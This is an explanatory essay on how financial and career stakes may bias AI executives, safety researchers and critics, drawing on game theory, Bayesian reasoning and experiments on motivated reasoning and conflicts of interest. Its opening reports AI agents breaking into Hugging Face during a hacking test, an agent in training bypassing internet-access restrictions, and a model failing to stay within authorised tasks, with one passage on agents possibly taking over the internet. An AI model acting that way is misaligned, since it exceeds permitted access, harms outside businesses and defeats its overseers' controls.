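In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

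These decisions delayed OpenAI while its competitors carried on, which no company in the simple game would accept. The game assumes that a disaster hurts both companies equally, but OpenAI's own agents had attacked another business, so OpenAI would have taken most of the blame for a second attack. It had good commercial reasons to hold back a product that might break into other people's computers, whatever its executives thought about the danger to humanity.

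The pauses therefore show that OpenAI's executives weren't ignoring the faults in their models, but they are weak evidence of what the executives believe about larger risks. It would help to know whether the company also paused after similar failures that no outsider had heard about. If it did, fear of blame would be a less likely explanation.

### Offers to slow down together

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, the company's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

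The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Limits on the pace of development would need agreement between companies and help from governments, and he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the game's prediction for an executive who takes the risk seriously and doesn't want to slow down alone.

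Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

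An offer to slow down if everyone else does commits a company to nothing until everyone else accepts, so Amodei and Altman could have made it without meaning it. Altman also told OpenAI's staff in a meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to an Irish Times article first published by The New York Times, but he must have known that such remarks leak. The messages that Anthropic employees exchanged after Coxon resigned are better evidence of what people there believed. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying."

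Zuckerberg's position is harder to interpret. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch them. A common slowdown might preserve that lead, so the head of a company behind them has a reason to oppose it whether or not he thinks AI is dangerous. He may also believe that each company can decide for itself when to delay a model. Meta's internal risk estimates would help clarify his motives, especially any from before the idea of a common slowdown came up.

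### Share offerings and antitrust law

Amodei's appeal also came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was asking for a slower race while winning it. A warning that AI might take over the internet could work as advertising because it implies that the product is extremely powerful, but it could also frighten off investors.

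Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that 93 of the filing's 335 pages were about risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies often list every risk they can think of, and omitting one can lead to lawsuits, so the list doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic was worried. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic played down the danger in the filing to sound like a normal company.

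The wish to sell shares is not a very useful explanation if critics can use it to account for both exaggeration and understatement. A better test is when the warnings began, which was before the share offering. Amodei warned the Senate about the misuse of AI in 2023, and Altman wrote the same year that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". The offering may have affected the timing and wording of the later warnings, but it can't explain why the two men started giving them.

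Antitrust law gives companies another reason to avoid a joint slowdown. It restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay new products could look like an attempt to protect profits. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when this would clearly do good. In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), he warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Two people told The New York Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about this, and Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" in his essay.

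If the companies are right about the law, they can't reach the better outcome in the game by private agreement and need the government to impose it. But the legal obstacle is also convenient, because an executive can safely offer to slow down with his rivals if he expects the lawyers to forbid it. American companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. An executive who meant the offer would have good reason to ask, or at least to have his lawyers draft an agreement that might pass.

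### A delay after the listing

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, proposed a law to govern the pace of AI development and described what Anthropic was already doing. The company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the training delay and that the delay would last longer if progress on security and alignment was too slow.

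Unlike the September offer, this was a cost Anthropic accepted without waiting for its competitors. Falling behind schedule can be expensive, because more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. Amodei was also risking his own money, since he was worth $22.7 billion on the first day of trading.

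But Anthropic's new rules for itself are much looser than the ones Amodei wants for everyone. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on its successors, except for safety work, whereas the law he proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Competition would explain the difference. Someone who thinks a long wait is necessary, but would fall behind rivals that don't wait, will impose a short one and ask for a law that requires everyone to wait longer.

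The six-week delay is also small given how fast the company is moving. Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* says that Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks of the next year would still make as much progress that year as it would have made in about 21 months at the earlier pace.

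Anthropic may have described an ordinary delay as a safety measure. Its training schedule from before the decision could show whether it did. If the chips, data and staff were ready for a November start, the delay was a real sacrifice. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow. It would be odd to move so many people only to disguise a late start.

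Anthropic also couldn't easily have blamed its shareholders if it had decided not to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), a special class of shares gives Amodei and the other six founders 50.1% of the votes, and a trust set up to protect the company's mission can elect or remove most of the board. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders, though the founders can lose money by going slower.

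### Lobbying for and against rules

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans. Anthropic asked for amendments, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules instead. That was consistent with Altman's suggestion to the Senate in 2023 that powerful models be licensed, but it is easy to prefer a federal law when Congress isn't about to pass one. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026).

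In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess risks both before training a model and before releasing it, and would let the government block models that failed safety tests. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The proposal would allow development to continue, and Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

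Other critics think Anthropic wants rules because they would protect it from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* raises the concern that safety tests would become a way to restrict open models, which anyone can download and which compete with Anthropic's products. In this version of the game, companies gain from a rule even if they see no danger.

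Some of Amodei's other requests count against that reading. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would be more likely to ask for one lenient national law and immunity from lawsuits. But he also wants to stop exports of advanced chips to China, which would hurt some of Anthropic's competitors and cost Anthropic very little.

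Anthropic's internal forecasts would show whether it expected the law to increase its market share. Another test is whether its lobbyists would support a version that exempted small companies. When a company praises regulation in public, its instructions to lobbyists are better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's essays.

### Does collective denial fit?

In Bénabou's model of collective denial, people ignore bad news more readily when their colleagues' denial would harm them. He didn't write about AI companies, and nobody seems to have tested the model on them, so applying it here is an inference. But AI companies largely meet the conditions under which he expects denial to spread.

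AI companies are to some extent exposed to one another's accidents. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident involving any developer's AI could bring a public backlash and new laws that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. AI companies would also find it hard to leave the business. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and nearly all of its revenue comes from AI. Each company's haste also adds to the danger for the others, so an executive who accepts that AI is dangerous has reason to fear her competitors' work as well as her own company's.

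The two-company game strengthens the prediction. If executives would race whether or not they accepted the danger, denying it would comfort them without making their decision worse.

Yet several of the industry's leaders, and many of their staff, often say publicly that the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. In the model, employees tend to follow their leaders into denial, but in September employees at several companies were urging their executives to pause. The messages between Anthropic employees don't fit the model either, because people in denial would not have been discussing the danger in private all along. Connor Leahy, who lobbies for AI regulation at the nonprofit ControlAI, thinks people in the field had kept quiet because they feared seeming alarmist, which is a more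 ordinary explanation for silence than denial.

Bénabou accepts that bad enough news can end denial, and the attack on Hugging Face may have done so for some people. But Amodei and Altman had been warning about AI for years before the attack. Denial may also be more common at companies whose leaders say little about the dangers of AI, since executives who write long essays about them are unlikely to be typical.

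Denial could also be affecting narrower beliefs about whether the risk can be managed. Amodei accepts that AI could be catastrophic, but he writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic's existence can make the whole industry safer. Those beliefs let him accept the bad news and stay in his job, though they may also be true. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of how the company would find this out. Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance with the thresholds in its old Responsible Scaling Policy, but it gave up the promise attached to them, partly because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one.

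## Does a motive show that someone is wrong?

Anthropic's leaders have a strong motive to believe that their company must stay in front, but that doesn't make the belief false. Philosophers use the term genetic fallacy for the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream wasn't evidence that benzene is a ring, but Kekulé was right.

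In an essay from the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism". He invented a man called Ezekiel Bulver, who at five hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone, since he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they became so silly. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis insists that critics must prove a man mistaken before they look for the causes of his mistake.

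Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking can't tell whether the man is right by studying his hopes, and has to check the sum. If the sum is wrong, the friend can then ask what led the man astray. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the distinction behind this example. All beliefs have causes, and a reason is a special kind of cause, but Bulverists think that they have reasons while their opponents have only causes.

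However, Lewis's friend can see the accounts. If the accounts had burnt and the friend had only the man's word, it would matter a great deal whether the man tends to think he has more money than he does.

### Arguments and testimony

Anyone can check an argument, whoever makes it. When the battery engineer blames the chargers, her manager can find out how many owners of healthy batteries used the same charger, and her shares don't affect the answer. But if she says only that she has examined the cell and thinks it is safe, she is giving testimony, and he has to consider how reliable she is.

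Most real arguments contain some testimony. A company's safety report might describe twenty tests and reason correctly from their results, but readers can't tell from the report whether the company ran five more tests and left them out. A motive suggests what to look for, but it doesn't show that any tests are missing.

Some invented numbers show how much a stake should matter. Suppose two experts examine an AI system and each says it is either safe or unsafe. One is independent, and the other owns shares in the company that built it.

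| | Independent expert | Expert with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying "unsafe" if the system is unsafe | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of saying "unsafe" if the system is safe | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "Safe" multiplies the odds of safety by | 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75 | 0.99 / 0.7 = 1.4 |
| "Unsafe" multiplies the odds of danger by | 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 | 0.3 / 0.01 = 30 |
| Probability of safety after "safe", starting from 50% | 83% | 59% |
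| Probability of danger after "unsafe", starting from 50% | 94% | 97% |

The shareholder's reassurance is much weaker evidence than the independent expert's, but it should still make a listener slightly more confident that the system is safe. It would be a mistake to take it as a sign of danger, unless the shareholder is more likely to reassure people about an unsafe system than about a safe one. That could happen if the company speaks up only when something has gone wrong.

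An independent expert's opinion is also weak evidence if she knows little about the system. Suppose she sees only what the company publishes, and so calls half of the unsafe systems unsafe, along with a fifth of the safe ones. Her saying that a system is safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, barely more than the shareholder's word does. People with a stake in a technology often know the most about it, so ignoring them altogether would throw away a lot of information.

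### Warnings against interest

The shareholder's warning is stronger evidence than the independent expert's because her stake prevents a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. She is a fifth as likely as the independent expert to call a safe system unsafe, but three-eighths as likely to call an unsafe system unsafe. If her false-alarm rate were 0.02 instead of 0.01, her warning would multiply the odds of danger by 15, slightly less than the independent expert's would.

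American courts use similar reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, but a judge can admit an absent person's statement if it was so damaging to that person's interests that a reasonable person would not have made it without believing it.

Jacob Coxon gave up unvested shares to leave Anthropic, which is strong evidence that he was sincere, but sincere people can still be wrong. How much his warning should change anyone else's estimate of the danger depends on how often sincere experts are wrong about such things. Nobody knows how often that is, because there are no past cases of superhuman AI to check their judgments against.

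The number of people who could have given a warning also matters. Suppose 100 shareholders examine the system and make their mistakes independently. Even if the system is safe, the chance that at least one of them calls it unsafe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If it is unsafe, about 30 should say so. A newspaper that reports one warning without mentioning the other 99 shareholders therefore gives its readers very little evidence that the system is unsafe.

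The opposite mistake is to treat warnings as independent when they aren't. Two independent warnings from expert shareholders would multiply the odds of danger by 30 × 30 = 900. But if both experts relied on the same faulty test, the second warning adds almost no evidence. Many of the 1,171 people who signed the AI employees' letter had presumably read the same research and talked to one another, so their number is better evidence of how common the worry is than of whether it is correct.

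Finally, a warning may harm the speaker's interests less than it seems to. An executive who calls his product dangerous might lose some customers but impress investors, and an employee who resigns might already have a job at an organisation that agrees with her.

### Do people who want limits have a motive too?

Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers". If the danger turned out to be small, safety organisations would lose donations and some of their staff would lose their jobs. People who had spent years predicting a catastrophe would also lose standing.

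The same calculation applies to experts whose funding depends on alarm. Suppose one of them says "unsafe" about 90% of unsafe systems and 30% of safe ones. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, but her saying that a system is safe multiplies the odds of safety by 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. Her reassurance is stronger evidence than the independent expert's, for the same reason that the shareholder's warning is.

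Critics often single out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superhuman AI to kill everyone unless governments stop its development. They point out that MIRI pays its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, $600,000 a year, and that its donors might leave if he announced that the risk was low. His defenders reply that he could earn as much elsewhere, and that working on AI capabilities pays far better than warning about AI risk. OpenAI has offered $310,000 to $460,000, plus shares, for a research job on its catastrophic risk team.

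This reply is right about some people and wrong about others, because a person's financial motive depends on what she would earn after changing her mind. A researcher who earns $200,000 at a safety nonprofit and could earn $600,000 at an AI company would gain financially by deciding that the danger was exaggerated. A campaigner who earns $120,000 at the same nonprofit and could earn only $80,000 elsewhere would lose money by deciding the same thing.

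Standing and self-respect matter too, and they are harder to measure. Yudkowsky started MIRI to build superhuman AI. He says he told its main funder in 2001 that making such an AI safe might be a problem, although the funder had been paying for rapid progress. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical safety research would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned to warning the public. He says a gift of cryptocurrency he received was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He has been willing to risk his funding for his opinions, but both changes of mind made him more worried about AI, so his record doesn't show how readily he would accept that he had worried too much.

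People on the other side can also point to their records. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, says he was publicly sceptical of the case for AI risk from at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. If so, his scepticism more likely made him willing to start the company than came from owning shares in it, although owning them could make it harder for him to change his mind.

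Both camps are particularly vulnerable to bias because there is so little direct evidence about superhuman AI. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only where events follow regular patterns and experts have been able to learn them from feedback. Chess players and firefighters get that feedback, but people who forecast the effects of superhuman AI don't. A forecaster who leans towards a comfortable answer, or towards a frightening one that justifies her career, may therefore never find out if she is wrong.

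The way a forecaster sets out a question can greatly change the answer. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities. Nate Soares of MIRI has instead listed things that would all have to go right to avoid one. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how likely any of the steps is and gives each a probability of 60%. If disaster requires six such steps, its probability is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If safety requires six, the probability of disaster is about 95%. The two lists contain different steps, so the same guess need not suit both. But a forecaster who wants a particular answer can largely determine the result by choosing a list, and still feel that she has been careful at every step.

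Companies can also have a financial motive for wanting limits. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed legal competitors for a day. Andreessen applies this to AI. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are the heads of established companies. If safety tests cost $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but half of revenue for a start-up with $40 million.

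That gives established companies a reason to support such a rule, and legislators a reason to look closely at who would bear its costs. But the companies' motive doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary. The bootleggers' profits from the law had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right that drinking on Sundays did harm.

### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

People at AI companies often argue that if they stopped, someone less responsible would build the same systems. The argument is convenient for them, but it may also be true. Its truth depends on several premises, most of which researchers could test.

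| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| If we stopped, others would build the same thing about as soon | Whether rivals take over the staff, chips and customers of a company that delays, and how soon they match the model it held back |
| They would be more careless than we are | Outside evaluators' results from the same safety tests on every company's models |
| Our work doesn't make the others go faster | Whether rivals bring their releases forward, or raise more money, after ours |
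| By staying in front, we make the others safer | Whether rivals copy our safeguards, and whether they keep them when it is expensive |
| We couldn't do more good by stopping | Whether governments and rivals become readier to accept a common limit after a company withdraws |

Anthropic's own history is a small test of these premises. The company said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Holding Claude back therefore delayed the public release of such systems by a few months at most, which supports the first premise. But ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and competing products, which counts against the third premise for whichever company goes first.

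The argument that someone less scrupulous will step in if you don't is weaker for AI than for some other trades. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, opposed a halt to arms sales to Saudi Arabia, arguing that it would leave "a space that would rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites this as an example of the reasoning. If a buyer wants a fixed number of bombs, each one that Britain sells replaces one from somebody else. But a careful AI company doesn't stop a careless one from building its own system. Suppose the other companies together create a 15% risk of disaster, and a careful company would add 4 percentage points by joining them. It makes the world safer only if its influence reduces the others' risk by more than 4 points, and being more careful than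 they are doesn't guarantee that.

Every leading company can also make this argument about the others. Several of them could be more careful than the worst, but they can't all be the most careful. An executive who finds the argument convincing could ask whether she would accept it from her least favourite competitor and, if not, what evidence shows that her own company is different.

### Experiments on the replacement excuse

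Economists call "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse. To see how it affects behaviour, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered students in Bonn €10 each to have a healthy mouse gassed. Of the 124 students who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice would die if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6% took it, and every group lost all its mice. (A laboratory had bred the mice for research and would otherwise have killed them all, as the students learned afterwards.)

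A second experiment gave students a choice between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When students decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups where one selfish member was enough to cancel everyone's donation, 58.3% kept it, and that share rose by 12.5 percentage points when they played again. Students who decided alone behaved much the same the second time.

The students don't seem to have talked themselves into the excuse that their own choice would probably make no difference. Based on how people actually behaved, the chance that all seven other members of a charity group would refuse the money was about 0.2%. The students thought it was much higher, and so did outsiders, whom Falk and colleagues paid for accurate guesses and who had nothing to gain from believing that one person's choice was irrelevant. The excuse was therefore better than the students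 realised. Yet if all eight members of a group had refused, the charity would have received €120. Each student could truthfully say that refusing would probably achieve nothing, partly because the others could say the same. About 18% of those who thought they had no chance of making a difference refused the money anyway.

Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses and went to prison for it, later said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse what he did. He may have been right on both counts, since a person can be replaceable and still be wrong to take part.

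Social disapproval might limit the excuse, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2017 working paper, Bartling and Özdemir reported "a clear pattern" in which people did not use the excuse when a social norm condemned the selfish choice, and used it more when there was no such norm. In the published version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), they say only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

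Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, found that a norm against harmful trades was not enough to prevent them. Their participants could profit from trades that cancelled donations for measles vaccines. In one market, any trader could supply all the demand, so nobody could prevent a trade by refusing to make it. In that market, 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them very little and did comparatively large harm, compared with 16% in a market where each person could trade once and 32% where each could trade three times. Participants thought trading was about equally inappropriate in all three markets. They also traded more when the researchers led them to expect others to trade more.

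Merely hearing the excuse may affect what people choose. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, analysed how 2,369 Germans chose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight and a train journey to Paris. Some read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. They were more likely than the others to make the selfish choice, especially about travel and clothing, and thought that more people would do the same. They may have changed that belief to fit the excuse, or they may simply have believed the statement, which suggested that other people might take the flight.

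These experiments cover only half of the AI companies' argument, because the other students and traders would have done the same harm rather than worse, and nobody claimed to be taking part in order to reduce it. But the results show that being replaceable can change what people do even when they see the situation fairly accurately and disapprove of their own choice. So when an AI researcher uses the argument, it may be her real reason for staying, and she need not have deceived herself about the danger.

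### Bias in other people

Most people find it easier to see such motives in others than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described common biases to students and airport travellers, who rated themselves as less prone to these biases than other people. In another experiment, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read how a bias could have inflated their ratings, and still insisted that the ratings were objective. In a third, people took a test and judged its validity. They considered another participant's self-serving verdict biased, but not their own.

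Pronin and Matthew Kugler offered an explanation in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007). People look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, and in others by looking at what they do. Motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so they find no bias in themselves. Intelligence doesn't seem to help. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did better on cognitive tests had, if anything, slightly larger blind spots.

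People also tend to overestimate how much self-interest influences others. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner found that students overestimated how much a payment would increase their peers' willingness to give blood. Someone who hears an AI researcher oppose limits on AI may similarly overestimate how much the researcher's shares influence that view, and may also mistake different prior beliefs for bias.

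The battery engineer could think back over the weekend and remember considering only chargers, temperatures and failure rates. She might then remember that the colleague who gave her the file has warned about this cell for years and would look very good if the company recalled it. He could review his own bench tests just as honestly, see only evidence that the cell is faulty, and remember that she owns shares.

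## What reduces the bias?

The engineer and her colleague both looked honestly for bias in their own reasoning and found none, so telling them to look again is unlikely to help. Researchers have instead tried changing how people examine evidence, what they tell others about their interests, who pays them, and what happens to them if they speak up.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, repeated the capital punishment experiment, in which supporters and opponents had each found fault with the study they disliked. They asked some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if identical methods had produced the opposite result. Asking readers to be fair did little. Readers who considered the opposite judged the two studies more evenly,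 and the views of supporters and opponents no longer moved further apart. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. Together, the two experiments had 150 participants.

The engineer could ask herself the same question. If the cell had passed both of the laboratory's bench tests, would she have complained that the garage was too hot, or that two tests prove very little?

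The capital punishment experiment doesn't show that the method works on people with a stake in the conclusion, because its readers may have been following their prior beliefs rather than their wishes. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a better test, a later version of their lawsuit experiment. When participants had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, only 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who made no list. Only reading about the bias didn't help; participants then expected the other side to be biased but didn't change their own predictions.

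Thinking of reasons why a judgement might be wrong can also help experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency of a suggested figure to pull people's estimates towards it. They had German car experts value a used car after hearing either a high or a low price. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks, but by only about 350 if the experts first gave reasons why the suggested price might be wrong. None of the experts stood to gain from a particular answer, though.

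In all these experiments, someone else told people to consider the opposite. An engineer who wants to keep her job may not think to do this, or may list a few weak objections to her own view and feel reassured. A colleague would probably come up with stronger objections.

### Reducing the threat

Another approach is to make the conclusion less painful. In a self-affirmation exercise, people write about something they value, such as their family, before they read the unwelcome evidence. In theory, this reminds them of their good qualities, which makes it easier to admit a mistake. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported in 2000 that the exercise made people more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment.

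Later research found smaller effects or none. In 2015 Tracy Epton and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on health warnings like Kunda's caffeine article. On average, self-affirmation made people more willing to accept the warning by 0.17 standard deviations, which means the average participant who did the exercise was more accepting than about 57% of those who didn't. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, brought together studies by separate teams, using different exercises and outcomes, and found that self-affirmation had little effect on political beliefs and attitudes. Someone whose career is at stake might respond differently, but that would need to be tested separately.

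Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a more direct exercise in his 2008 essay *Leave a Line of Retreat*. According to a summary in *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat*, people who want to judge an unpleasant idea should first imagine that it is true and work out what they would do. This should make them less afraid of the idea, and so less likely to reject it immediately. The engineer would imagine that the company had closed, work out how long her savings would last and who else might hire her, and only then decide whether the cell was faulty.

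This advice has not been tested. One reader objected that picturing a different world is no reason to believe in it, and might sway only people who had never thought about their reasons. But Yudkowsky doesn't offer the exercise as evidence, and the engineer would still have to judge the file afterwards.

Campbell and Kay's experiments give some indirect support, because Republicans accepted climate science more readily when the remedy suited them. But the experimenters changed the remedy, whereas the engineer's plan would not change what she stands to lose. She might read the file more calmly if she found that she could get another job within a month, but if she found that she would lose her house, she could dread the outcome more and be more inclined to deny the problem.

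### Disclosing the interest

A company could instead tell everyone about the engineer's shares, without trying to change how she reasons. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest, using jars of coins. Clients saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned money for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could study the jar up close and sent the client a suggested figure. Some advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. Others earned more when the client guessed high, and some of their clients knew about this conflict.

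| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average guess by the client |
|---|---|---|
| From an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From a high guess, without the client knowing | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From a high guess, with the client knowing | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosing the conflict made clients more sceptical. They guessed $6.02 below the advice when they knew about the conflict and $3.35 below it when they didn't, a difference of $2.67. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4.00, so the clients still guessed higher than if nobody had told them.

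*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) gives two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it, and they feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. Clients corrected for the conflict of interest better when they could compare the biased advice with unbiased advice. In 2013, Sunita Sah and colleagues found that clients who trusted an adviser less after disclosure could also feel more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation.

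Disclosure doesn't always backfire. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, more of them declined if they had to disclose it. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used jars of coins but let advisers build a reputation. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, accept that feedback, penalties and professional norms might reduce the harm, but argue that disclosure has looked most effective in experiments that made the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious.

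The engineer isn't lying. If she discloses that she owns shares before saying the cell is safe, her manager learns something useful but still has to guess how much to discount her opinion. An independent engineer's report on the same file would help him more.

### Changing who pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors measured the pollution from industrial plants, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half of the 473 plants kept the old system. The researchers assigned auditors to the rest at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent team repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned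 more for accurate measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out how much they were emitting.

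This is much stronger evidence of what works in a real industry than a laboratory experiment would be. But the new system changed several things at once, and the repeat measurements or the bonus may have mattered more than the lottery.

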